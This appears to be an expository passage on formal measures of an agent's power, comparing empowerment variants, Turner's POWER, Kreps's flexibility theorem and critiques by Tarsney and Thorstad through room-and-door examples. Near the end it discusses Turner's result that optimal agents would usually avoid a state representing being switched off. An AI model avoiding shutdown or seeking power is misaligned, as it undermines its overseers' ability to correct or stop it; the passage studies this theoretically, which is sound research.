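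In many applications the sensor registers the whole relevant state, which removes the problem of unperceived effects but means that the lamps count again. The prisoner with ten lamps has 10 bits of empowerment if his sensor registers every lamp, and 0 if it registers only which room he is in. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. This could exclude the lamps, but someone then has to specify what the agent seeks to control. Without such a restriction, empowerment does not depend on the agent's goals. Klyubin and colleagues accept this for a creature that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. The eyes and the flash add to its empowerment whether or not they are of any use to it.

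### Fixed plans and responsive ones

The original definition covers only sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance. Engineers call this *open-loop* control. In *closed-loop* control, the agent responds to what it sees along the way. The difference can matter a great deal when events are partly random, but it doesn't matter in a deterministic world, where the agent could have predicted everything it sees.

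Suppose an agent at an entrance is sent to a left or a right anteroom with equal probability. Each anteroom has two doors, A and B. In the left anteroom, door A leads to the first room and door B to the second. In the right anteroom, door A leads to the second room and door B to the first. If the agent has to choose a door before it enters, it ends up in a random room whatever it chooses, so its two-step empowerment is 0. But if it can see which anteroom it is in before choosing, it can go to whichever room it wants. It then controls, in the ordinary sense, which room it ends up in, but the original definition doesn't count this control.

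Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, replace fixed sequences by policies that may depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far. They define *process empowerment* as the highest mutual information, over all such policies, between the final state and the whole history of actions and intermediate states that led to it:

$$\mathfrak{E}^{PR}_n(s) = \max_{\text{feedback policies}} I(S_n;\; S_1, \dots, S_{n-1},\, A_0, \dots, A_{n-1} \mid S_0 = s).$$

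In the building with two anterooms this comes to 1 bit, as it should.

Tiomkin and colleagues' main demonstration is a simulated windy bridge. A grid has a narrow strip of land on the left and a large open area on the right, joined by a bridge three steps long with fatal water on either side. At each step, the wind may move the agent to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. Open-loop empowerment drops as the agent approaches the middle of the bridge, because most fixed sequences of steps end in the water, and rises again after the middle. Process empowerment rises all the way across, because a policy can correct for each gust. The two measures agree when there is no wind, and the gap between them grows as the wind gets stronger. Tiomkin and colleagues compare the open-loop agent to a robot crossing blindfolded. Process empowerment is clearly closer to the ordinary idea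 of power here, because we usually judge what people can do by assuming they can see and respond to what happens.

However, the formula counts the information that intermediate states carry about the final state, as well as the information that actions carry. Suppose chance again sends the agent to one of two anterooms, but each anteroom now has a single exit, leading to its own room. The agent can't influence anything, but the anteroom it passes through fully determines where it ends up, so process empowerment is 1 bit, the same as in the building where the agent had complete control. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their quantity includes the influence of observed states. They describe a version that would measure only the effect of the actions while still letting the agent respond to what it sees, but they don't have an equally convenient algorithm for it.

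### Control over the whole path

Turner and colleagues give two counterexamples to empowerment, both in deterministic worlds. In the first, a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. This happens at the hub if each of its rooms sends the agent back there on the next step. After an odd number of steps, the agent can be in any of three rooms, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. After an even number, it is always back in the hub, so its empowerment is 0. The value never converges as the horizon grows, even though the agent keeps getting the same choice.

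In their second counterexample, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon but give the agent different amounts of control over its path. Two buildings can illustrate this. In both, the agent picks one of two anterooms and then moves on to one of two final rooms, where it stays. In the first building, each anteroom leads only to its own final room. In the second, each anteroom leads to both. In either building, the agent can be in either of two rooms after one or more steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But the agent can pass through the left anteroom and finish in the right-hand final room only in the second building.

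Process empowerment doesn't help in either case. It still measures information about only the final state, and Tiomkin and colleagues show that it equals open-loop empowerment whenever the world is deterministic.

Measuring information about the whole path does help, and Klyubin and colleagues already allowed for this in 2005, when they noted that the sequence of sensor readings could replace the last one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a version of this kind that also lets the agent respond to what it sees. At each step, they take the information that the agent's actions so far provide about the new state, beyond what the earlier states already provide, and then add up these amounts:

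$$\mathfrak{E}^{\text{path}}_n(s) = \max_{\text{feedback policies}} \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_0, \dots, A_{t-1};\, S_t \mid S_0 = s,\, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}).$$

The sum is called *directed information*. In a deterministic world its maximum is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths the agent can take. With a horizon of two steps, the three versions give the following values in bits:

| Situation | Fixed sequences, final state | Process empowerment | Whole path |
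|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hub | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Hub whose rooms send the agent back | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Chance picks the anteroom, agent picks the exit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance picks the anteroom, one exit each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent picks the anteroom, one exit each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent picks the anteroom, then either final room | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cell with one lamp | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The whole-path version gives sensible results for all four buildings with anterooms but fails in the last row. There, a prisoner who can flip one lamp at each step has two free choices in two steps, enough to rank him above an agent in the hub. After a hundred steps he has 100 bits, while the agent in the hub still has 1.58.

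A related problem is that the total for the hub whose rooms send the agent back now grows without limit, by 1.58 bits every second step. Dividing by the horizon gives that hub a stable rate of about 0.79 bits per step, but it also pushes the ordinary hub's score towards 0, the score of the bare cell. Another option is to discount the information in each action over time, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* does when it turns empowerment into a reward for a learning agent. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ordinary hub still scores 1.58 bits, the hub that the agent returns to scores about 8.3, and the prisoner with the lamp scores 10.

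Turner and colleagues suggest a more restrictive repair that counts only the paths produced by stationary policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. In the hub whose rooms send the agent back, such a policy uses the same door every time, so there are three possible paths and the score is 1.58 bits at every horizon. The two buildings from the second counterexample still score 1 and 2 bits. If the prisoner's lamp starts off, he can leave it off, switch it on for good or flip it at every step. These three paths also give him 1.58 bits, so his score now equals the hub agent's instead of exceeding it. With two lamps that he can set as he likes at each step, he has 49 paths once the horizon reaches four steps, and his score rises to 5.6 bits.

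## Averaging how well an agent could pursue many goals

The prisoner's lamps raise his empowerment whether or not anyone cares about them. POWER instead depends on what an agent might want. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, calculates it by averaging how well an agent could do at each of a very large number of goals.

Most of these goals are arbitrary assignments of numbers to states, so it isn't obvious what success at them has to do with power. Turner said on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that the idea came from trying to stop a simulated robot from doing damage while it carried out a task. He penalised the robot for changing its ability to pursue randomly generated goals. In one test, it could take a short path that shoved a box irreversibly into a corner or a slightly longer path around the box, and the penalty favoured the longer path. This worked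 even though the random goals contained no information about what people wanted, and in larger environments a single random goal was enough. At first, Turner could explain this only informally, by saying that abilities tend to go together. For example, someone who dies can't do anything, and someone who becomes faster gets better at many things. He worked on POWER to find out what in the structure of the world makes abilities go together.

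### From one goal to many

The calculation begins with a single reward function. Suppose an agent's rewards are 0.4 at the hub and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 in the three rooms. It should take the second door. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its optimal value at the hub is 0.4 for the present step plus 0.9 at every later step, discounted:

$$0.4 + 0.9 \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 0.4 + 8.1 = 8.5.$$

The next step is to repeat this for every reward function and average the results. That requires a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, and different distributions can give different averages. A simple choice is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The *average optimal value* of a state is then

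$$V^*_{\text{avg}}(s, \gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma)\right].$$

The agent at the hub will always go to the room with the highest reward, so we need the expected value of the best of three draws. The chance that all three draws are at most $x$ is $x^3$, and so the expected best is $\int_0^1 (1 - x^3)\,dx = 3/4$. In general, the best of $n$ draws has an expected value of $n/(n+1)$. The hub's own reward averages 1/2, which gives

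$$V^*_{\text{avg}}(h, \gamma) = \frac12 + \frac34 \cdot \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

or 7.25 when $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent in the cell gets the cell's reward at every step, whatever it happens to be, so its average optimal value is $\frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 5$.

We need to maximise before averaging, because if we averaged the rewards first, every room would be worth 1/2 and three doors would be no better than one. The agent benefits from having three doors because it knows its goal when it picks one, even though whoever is scoring the hub doesn't know that goal.

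### Two corrections

Turner removes two features of average optimal value. The average includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot change. It also grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the hub's value is 74.75 and the cell's is 50, and at $\gamma = 0.999$ they are 749.75 and 500.

To correct for the present state, subtract its reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an average reward of 1/2, this leaves 6.75 for the hub and 4.5 for the cell. To keep the number finite, divide by the total weight of all future steps, which is $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 9 in this case. The hub ends up with 0.75 and the cell with 0.5. The complete formula is

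$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

POWER is therefore an average reward per step, from the next step onwards, for an agent that acts optimally for a randomly drawn goal. Earlier steps count for more unless the agent is perfectly patient. The formula doesn't apply directly when $\gamma$ is 0 or 1, so POWER is defined there as its limit. When rewards are independent and share one distribution, neither correction changes how states rank at a given discount rate. The corrections mainly make scores comparable between discount rates.

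The hub scores 3/4 and the cell 1/2 at every discount rate. A room also scores 1/2 once the agent has entered it. Turner proves that, when rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, a state has the minimum score exactly when it leaves the agent only one possible future. In a model with five states, the highest possible score is 5/6, which a state gets if the agent can go from it to any of the five at the next step and stay there.

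The ratio between these scores depends on the range chosen for rewards, so the scores don't show that the prisoner has two-thirds as much power as the agent at the hub. If rewards ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the scores would be 1.5 and 1.75, although the building would be the same. Comparisons between differences in score are more meaningful. A second room raises the score by 1/6, a third by 1/12 and a fourth by 1/20. Each new room adds less because it helps only when it is better than all the others, and then usually by a small amount. Counting options gives each added room the same importance.

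The lamps remain a problem because the prisoner scores 1024/1025, much more than the agent at the hub, if each of his 1,024 lamp patterns is a separate state with its own independent reward.

### Unreliable doors and delays

Suppose again that each door leads to the intended room with probability 0.9 and to each of the others with probability 0.05. The agent still does best to try for its favourite room. On average, the best of the three rooms has a reward of 3/4, the middle one 1/2 and the worst 1/4, so POWER is

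$$0.9 \times \tfrac34 + 0.05 \times \tfrac12 + 0.05 \times \tfrac14 = 0.7125.$$

This is well above the 2/3 the agent would have with two reliable doors and no way into the third room, although the two situations have almost equal empowerment. The unreliable doors reduce the hub's advantage over the cell in POWER by only 15%, because an unreliable door is equivalent to one that works 85% of the time and otherwise sends the agent to a random room.

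The following table compares POWER with one-step empowerment and with the sum of the best probabilities of reaching each state. In every situation, the agent stays permanently in whichever room it enters.

| Situation | Sum of best probabilities | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with three reliable doors | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| Hub with three doors that work 90% of the time | 2.7 | 1.02 | 0.7125 |
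| Hub with two reliable doors | 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Hub where each door leads to one of the two rooms with a different number | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.625 |
| Hub where every door leads to a random room | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cell | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three measures rank these situations in the same order, but with different gaps between them. Under POWER, being able to avoid the worst room (the fourth row) is worth half of the hub's full advantage over the cell, which seems about right.

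POWER also replaces the choice of a horizon with the discount rate. If the agent has to wait before it gets a choice, its score is a weighted average of the score for having no choice and the score for the choice to come. With a wait of $\ell$ steps, the weight on the coming choice is $\gamma^\ell$. The corridor that leads only to the hub therefore scores

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12 + \gamma\cdot\tfrac34,$$

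which is 0.725 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Turner uses this to compare a choice among three states after one step's wait with an immediate choice between two. Waiting for the larger choice gives more POWER when $\gamma$ is above 2/3, and less when it is below. It seems reasonable that the answer should depend on how much the future matters. An empowerment calculation would give the two-way choice more at a horizon of one step and the three-way choice more at every longer horizon.

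POWER does better on the two deterministic examples that cause trouble for empowerment. In the hub whose rooms send the agent back, POWER is $(\frac34 + \frac{\gamma}{2})/(1+\gamma)$. This approaches 5/8 as the agent becomes more patient, and it doesn't jump between odd and even steps. For the two buildings with anterooms, POWER is higher where the agent can choose its anteroom and its final room separately. At $\gamma = 0.5$, that building scores 0.67, while the other, where the choice of anteroom settles the final room, scores 0.62. The difference disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because a single step in an anteroom hardly matters to an agent that will spend forever in the final room.

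However, one of these results is questionable. The hub whose rooms send the agent back scores lower than the ordinary hub, even though its agent can always choose again. It scores lower because each goal in the average stays fixed forever. An agent with a fixed goal gains nothing from being able to change its mind, and being sent back to the hub only keeps it away from its favourite room. If an agent's wants change, the ability to choose again is surely part of its power.

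### Kreps's theorem on flexibility

The economist David Kreps had studied a formula of the same form in 1979, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considered a person who picks a menu now and an item from it later. For example, a diner who books a restaurant for next week may prefer one that serves both fish and steak because she doesn't know which she will want. Kreps looked for conditions under which someone's ranking of menus could come from this kind of uncertainty.

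For a finite set of options and a complete, transitive ranking of menus, two conditions are enough:

1. Adding options never makes a menu worse: $A \cup B \succsim A$.
2. If adding $B$ to $A$ makes no difference, it still makes no difference once $A$ has grown. That is, $A \sim A \cup B$ implies $A \cup C \sim A \cup B \cup C$.

Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these conditions if and only if there is a finite list of possible tastes, each with a utility function $u_i$, such that the ranking follows

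$$v(A) = \sum_i \max_{x \in A} u_i(x).$$

The person behaves as if she went through her possible future tastes, found the best item on the menu for each, and added up the utilities of those items. POWER at the hub is the same calculation with reward functions as tastes and rooms as items, except that it takes an average over infinitely many reward functions instead of a sum. In a larger deterministic building, the items are whole paths, and the utility of a path is its discounted reward.

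Several rules for ranking menus are special cases of Kreps's formula. With a single taste, the formula becomes the rule that values a menu by its best option. If there is one taste for each room, and it assigns that room a utility of 1 and every other room 0, the sum is the number of rooms on the menu. So counting options also adds up success over goals, where each goal is met by exactly one option.

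Kreps's second condition is much weaker than the independence axiom that Pattanaik and Xu use, and it allows a duplicate option to add nothing. Suppose the first two rooms are so alike that they have the same utility under every taste. Adding the second room to the first then makes no difference, and by Kreps's condition it still makes no difference when the third room is also available. If every reward function in the average gives the two rooms the same reward, the second room also adds nothing to POWER, and the hub's POWER is 2/3 instead of 3/4. Rooms that are only similar can have similar but unequal rewards, in which case the second room adds a little.

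The same condition rules out Sen's view that an option can matter to a person who would never choose it. If someone wouldn't eat under any of the tastes on the list, neither Kreps's formula nor POWER assigns any value to having food available, although that is the difference between fasting and starving. Turner calls a path *dominated* if removing it would not lower the optimal value for any reward function. For example, a door that leads at random to one of two rooms is dominated when the agent can already choose between them reliably.

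Kreps's theorem gives some support to the form of POWER, since anyone who accepts his two conditions must rank menus as if by adding up each menu's value under different tastes. But it doesn't determine which tastes to include or how likely each is. Doubling a taste's utilities has the same effect on the sum as counting that taste twice, so we can't infer the probabilities from the ranking alone. The theorem also concerns how much a person values a menu, which may depend on how pleasant the items are as well as how much choice they offer. Turner's independent rewards remove the influence of pleasantness by giving every state the same prospects before the goal is known, so a burning cell and a comfortable one both score 1/2.

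### Policies the agent cannot find

A person's optimal value can depend on policies they could never find, such as the twitches that might incapacitate a dozen soldiers. Turner admits that this can give surprising results, and uses a lottery as a more familiar example. Anyone who can buy a ticket could in principle pick the winning one, so they count as able to win under POWER, although hardly anyone would say they have that power.

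The problem arises because POWER takes account of chance in the world but not of the agent's ignorance. Suppose a shop has 10,000 scratch cards on the counter and one of them wins. "Take card 4,817" is a policy, and if that card is the winner, an optimal agent that wants to win takes it every time. Now suppose the cards are blank and the shop picks a winner at random after the sale. Then no policy has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. A customer who can't see under the foil has the same poor chance in both shops, but his POWER is much higher in the one where the winning card already exists.

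A modeller could treat the customer's ignorance as chance by giving each card a 1 in 10,000 probability of winning. That works for one purchase by one customer. It would be wrong for the shop assistant who knows which card wins, so the model of the shop would have to depend on which person it describes.

Turner's own repair leaves the model of the world alone and changes the policies. It represents the agent's abilities by a function, $\mathrm{pol}$, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the best policy the agent knows about. Policy-relative POWER is the score the agent gets by following these policies:

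$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}_{R,\,a,\,s'}\left[V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s', \gamma)\right].$$

Here $R$ is drawn from the distribution of reward functions, $a$ is the action the agent's policy selects at $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. $V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}$ is the discounted reward from following the policy, which may be much less than the optimum. If $\mathrm{pol}$ always returns an optimal policy, the formula gives ordinary POWER.

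Turner illustrates this with an agent whose number of actions is a one followed by ten billion zeros. From the starting state, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon know how to reach both outcomes on the left and the fifth on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth.

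With $\gamma = 1$ and uniform rewards, the agent's score at the starting state depends on what it has learned:

- At first it knows nothing about the world and acts at random whatever its goal. Its score is the expected value of a single draw, 1/2, the same as a prisoner's.
- After some exploration, it can go to the best of the three outcomes it knows how to reach, which gives it 3/4.
- If it learns everything, it can go to the best of all five, and its score is 5/6.

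This fits the saying that knowledge is power. It also changes which way the agent should go if it wants more power. Ordinary POWER is higher on the right, which has three outcomes and scores 3/4, than on the left, which has two and scores 2/3. But an agent that doesn't know about the special actions can do only one thing on the right, so it scores 1/2 there and 2/3 on the left.

Policy-relative POWER can also fall below the prisoner's score. Suppose the agent at the hub has a faulty map, so that the door it thinks leads to its favourite room always leads to one of the other two. By symmetry, it ends up in its second-favourite and least favourite rooms equally often, so it scores 3/8. More options can therefore lower the score of an agent that chooses badly, though they never lower ordinary POWER. Some people would agree that the agent with the faulty map is worse off than the prisoner, but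 still say it has more power and is using it badly. For them, the measure comes close to the exercise fallacy again, because it scores what the agent would achieve instead of what it could achieve.

An agent's score also depends on when her knowledge is judged. A person who has an unread manual for a machine can't operate it now but could in an hour. If $\mathrm{pol}$ contains only the policies she knows now, the manual adds nothing to her score, but if it includes every policy she could eventually discover, her score may approach that of an optimal agent. The definition works with either choice, so whoever specifies $\mathrm{pol}$ still has to decide between them.

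### Why gaining POWER is not always optimal

Turner and colleagues prove that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. Turner defines POWER-seeking separately from what optimal agents pursue, because otherwise the result would be true by definition. At a given state and discount rate, one action seeks more POWER than another if the next state it leads to has higher POWER on average. Whether such an action is optimal for most goals depends on the environment.

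In one of his counterexamples, it is not. Put in terms of rooms, the agent starts on a landing with two doors. One leads to a lobby, from which the agent must enter one of two rooms that it can never leave. The other leads to a study, where the agent can stay as long as it likes or go on to the lobby. The agent can therefore end up in any of three places from the study, but only two from the lobby. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the study has a POWER of 3/4 and the lobby 2/3, so the agent seeks more POWER by going to the study.

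But going to the study is optimal for only about 1/3 of reward functions. The study and the two permanent rooms are equally likely to be the best place to end up. The agent should go to the study and stay there if the study is best, and go straight to the lobby if either of the other rooms is best. Going to the study and then the lobby is never better than both of these options, because its value is a weighted average of theirs. The study's extra POWER comes from the agent also being able to reach the lobby from there, which it can already do from the landing.

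So a state may offer a lot of power without being worth visiting. People often pass up power for the same reason. For example, a student who has already settled on law doesn't take a medical degree first, even though it would leave more careers open.

The connection is closer when the agent has to give up some outcomes to get others. Turner adapts a grid from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which the agent can stay permanently in any of eleven states. If rewards are independent and the agent is patient enough, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so avoiding any particular one is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions. Turner uses one of the states to represent the agent being switched off, and concludes that optimal agents would usually avoid it.

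Even so, an optimal agent differs from one that maximises POWER at every step. Suppose the agent at the hub could also wait there. Turner proves that with $\gamma = 1$, staying put is always among the actions that lead to the most POWER, because a perfectly patient agent loses nothing by waiting. Entering a room would lower the agent's POWER to 1/2, so an agent that cared only about POWER would wait in the hub forever. An agent that wanted to be in one of the rooms would go in. Turner compares this to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it.

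## Which goals count, and how much

The hub has more POWER than the cell when rewards are independent and uniform, but another distribution of goals can reverse the ranking. Suppose the only possible goal is to be in the cell, with a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The cell then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the hub has 0. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a dead end has maximal POWER because it is the only state rewarded.

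Averaging over many goals was supposed to keep the contented prisoner from counting as powerful, but it can't if the average includes only the goal he has. So either someone has to justify a particular distribution of goals, or the ranking has to hold, in some sense, whichever distribution one starts from.

### Letting the goals vote

Turner and colleagues try to show that the ranking holds for most distributions. They take any distribution of rewards and rearrange which states get which rewards. Each rearrangement gives a distribution, and together these form the *orbit* of the original. The orbit of the goal of being in the cell has five members, one for each state the agent might want to be in:

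| Only rewarded state | POWER of the hub | POWER of the cell | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0 | 0 | neither |
| First room | 1 | 0 | hub |
| Second room | 1 | 0 | hub |
| Third room | 1 | 0 | hub |
| Cell | 0 | 1 | cell |

The first row is a tie because POWER ignores the reward for the present state, and an agent that leaves the hub cannot return.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, which the hub wins by three to one. In their definition, the hub has at least as much POWER as the cell "for most distributions" if it never loses such a vote, whichever distribution $\mathcal{D}$ one starts from:

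$$\#\{\mathcal{D}' : \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(h) > \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(c)\} \;\ge\; \#\{\mathcal{D}' : \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(h) < \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(c)\},$$

where $\mathcal{D}'$ runs over the orbit of $\mathcal{D}$ and $\#$ means the number of members.

The hub's margin over the cell varies from orbit to orbit. If a goal gives five different rewards to the five states, there are 120 ways to arrange them. The cell is favoured only when it has a higher reward than all three rooms, which happens in 30 of the arrangements, and the other 90 favour the hub. If a goal gives 1 to every state except one, there are five arrangements, of which one favours the hub and four are ties. Rearranging independent uniform rewards doesn't change their distribution, so their orbit has a single member, which favours the hub.

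### Why the hub never loses

In Turner and colleagues' general result, Proposition 6.6, a future is the discounted time that some policy spends in each state. Suppose that relabelling the states by swapping pairs of them turns the futures available from one state into some of those available from another. Then the second state has at least as much POWER for most distributions over goals. Only the first state's futures that are uniquely best for some goal need to be matched in this way.

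As stated, the proposition doesn't quite cover the hub and the cell, because it includes the present state in each future, and the agent has to leave the hub but stays in the cell. The proof still works if we count only what happens from the next step onwards, which is all that POWER depends on. The agent's only future from the cell is then to stay there, while from the hub it can be in any one of the three rooms.

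Let $\phi$ be the operation of swapping the cell's reward with the first room's, and suppose that some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ favours the cell. The proof has three steps:

1. After the swap, the cell has the reward that the first room had before. An agent at the hub could have gone to the first room, so the hub's old POWER is at least the cell's new POWER.
2. The first room now has the reward that the cell had before. An agent at the hub can go there, so the hub's new POWER is at least the cell's old POWER.
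3. Since the cell had more POWER than the hub before the swap, these two facts combine into

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\phi\mathcal{D}}(c) \le \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(h) < \mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(c) \le \mathrm{POWER}_{\phi\mathcal{D}}(h).$$

So the swapped distribution favours the hub. The swap pairs every member of the orbit that favours the cell with a different member that favours the hub, so at least as many members favour the hub as favour the cell. Among the five one-state goals, the swap pairs the goal of being in the cell with the goal of being in the first room. The goals of being in the second or third room are left over, and they give the hub its majority.

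The result compares only two states at a time. Turner and colleagues point out that if one state beats a second in most of an orbit, and the second beats a third in most of it, the two rankings need not hold for the same members.

### What "most" should mean

*Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this isn't what anyone ordinarily means by "most distributions". It proposes starting with a broad, uninformative prior over all reward distributions and asking how probable it is that the hub has more POWER. This would cover the whole space of distributions, whereas an orbit covers only the rearrangements of one distribution. The post also suggests that the orbit method, in a sense, assumes its conclusion.

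This last charge has some merit. Weighting every member of an orbit equally treats a reward for being in the cell as exactly as important as a reward for being in the first room. Once we accept that, three rooms outrank one cell largely because there are more of them. Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom, that all single-option menus offer equal freedom, has a similar role in their theorem. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they weight the members of each orbit equally, and that some members may be more likely than others in practice.

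The result extends to any prior over distributions that is indifferent to which states get which rewards. The swap turns the set of distributions that favour the cell into a set that favours the hub, and such a prior must give both sets the same probability. The hub is therefore at least as likely to be ahead as the cell. Anyone who accepts this symmetry can reach the conclusion without choosing a particular prior, so the dispute is about whether to accept the symmetry.

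There is no uniform prior over distributions over reward functions, though it would be the obvious choice. A reward function on five states is a list of five numbers. If each lies between 0 and 1, the list is a point in a five-dimensional cube, and we can spread probability evenly over the cube. A *distribution* over reward functions assigns a probability to every region of the cube, and no finite list of numbers can describe all such distributions. The space of distributions therefore has infinitely many dimensions. According to the post, Turner and colleagues told a reviewer that such spaces have no counterpart to the uniform measure.

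A uniform measure gives a region the same size wherever we move it. In infinitely many dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has room for a ball of radius 1/4 halfway out along every axis, and these small balls don't overlap. They must all have the same size. If that size were positive, the large ball would be infinitely big, because it contains infinitely many of them. If it were zero, then in the usual spaces everything would have size zero, because a sequence of such balls can cover the whole space.

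The post illustrates the difficulty with an infinite-dimensional cube. That isn't the best example, because drawing each coordinate independently and uniformly does give the cube a uniform measure. Distributions are harder because their probabilities must add up to 1. For a single reward between 0 and 1, we can divide the range into equal bins and describe a distribution by listing the probability of each bin. If we choose uniformly among these lists, then with two bins the probability of the lower half is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 100 bins, it is between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95% of the time. As the bins become finer, it approaches 1/2, and a prior meant to favor no particular distribution ends up putting all its weight on the uniform one.

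The post proves that the question makes sense for any prior. A prior assigns probabilities only to *measurable* sets, so the set of distributions that give the hub more POWER has to be measurable. The difference in POWER between two states is the expected value of a fixed function of the rewards. That function is measurable because it involves only the rewards for the two states and the best of finitely many futures from each. Under the standard definition of measurable sets of distributions, the expected value of a measurable function is a measurable function of the distribution, so the set is measurable.

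The post then tries two priors, and its author considers both unsuccessful:

- *Certainty about one goal.* This prior draws a reward function uniformly and treats it as a distribution that is certain of that function. For the hub and the cell it gives the hub a probability of 3/4, since each of the three rooms and the cell is equally likely to have the highest reward. But this is just a count of individual goals. The prior gives no probability to distributions that leave any doubt about the goal.
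- *A Dirichlet process.* This prior draws random distributions scattered around a chosen centre, for which the post uses the uniform distribution. On average, they give any set of goals the probability that the centre gives it, so choosing the centre largely settles the answer. Each distribution drawn is also discrete, with all its probability on a countable list of reward functions, so the prior misses the continuous ones.

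The author still hopes to find a better prior, perhaps by counting reward functions that lead to the same behaviour as a single function. A commenter would instead look for the measure in physics.

The search is unnecessary if we only want to know how much POWER the hub has. POWER is already an average over reward functions, so averaging it over a prior on distributions gives the same number as using one blended distribution. We need the prior only to find the share of distributions under which the hub ranks higher.

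### Goals that are easy or hard to satisfy

Some comparisons of power hold for every distribution over goals. Removing the third door from the hub never increases the hub's POWER, because the agent could already have ignored that door. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) bases his simplest definition of power on this idea. He calls a probability distribution over outcomes a *lottery*. An agent has at least as much power in situation A as in situation B if it can bring about in A every lottery it can bring about in B. A stricter version requires the larger set of lotteries to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Making three doors 90% reliable instead of 60% meets this requirement, and it benefits every agent that isn't indifferent among the rooms.

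These definitions cannot compare the hub with the cell, because the agent at the hub can't bring about the outcome of being in the cell. Tarsney therefore adds versions that allow relabelling, much as Turner and colleagues do. He also defines a goal as random when every rearrangement of it is equally likely, no goal is ruled out in advance, and the chance of being indifferent to everything is zero.

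He then proves that even these conditions leave some situations without a ranking. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three up, and with three it fits the rooms. In one hub, each door rules out a different room and leads to either of the others with probability 1/2. In the other hub, each door leads to its own room with probability 3/5 and to each of the others with probability 1/5. The table shows what an agent can expect if it picks the best door for its goal:

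| Goals | Doors that rule out a room | Doors that favour a room |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One room is worth 1 and two are worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.625 | 0.6 |

The agent in the first row mainly needs to avoid the one bad room, while the agent in the second row needs the best possible chance of reaching the one good room. Rearranging the rewards among the rooms doesn't change which hub each type of agent prefers. The distributions in the first two rows exclude most goals, which violates Tarsney's conditions, but distributions that allow every goal can come as close to them as one likes.

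So symmetry between the rooms isn't enough to determine how much power an agent has; we also need to know how demanding the goals are. Turner and colleagues' vote doesn't determine a ranking either, since neither hub wins it for every starting distribution. Independent uniform rewards do give a ranking, but only by assuming a particular mix of easy and hard goals. Ordinary judgement may not give a definite answer either, since most people would probably want to know whether the agent was trying to avoid a disaster or win a prize. However, an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty has at least as much power as any other under all the versions that compare sets of lotteries directly.

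### Adding harmless states

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that adding states can easily change the result of Turner and colleagues' vote. In their main example, an agent can enter one of two regions or a dead end that represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other regions, and the vote favours entering Dreamland.

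The same thing happens if the prisoner can dream. With four dreams to choose from, four of the one-state goals favour the cell and three favour the hub. Thorstad argues that this leaves a defender of the theorem with two unattractive options. The defender can accept that agents would generally choose Dreamland, or say that a sophisticated agent would value all the dreams about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but a defender who gives it must abandon the style of argument that put the dead end last, because that argument depended on counting states.

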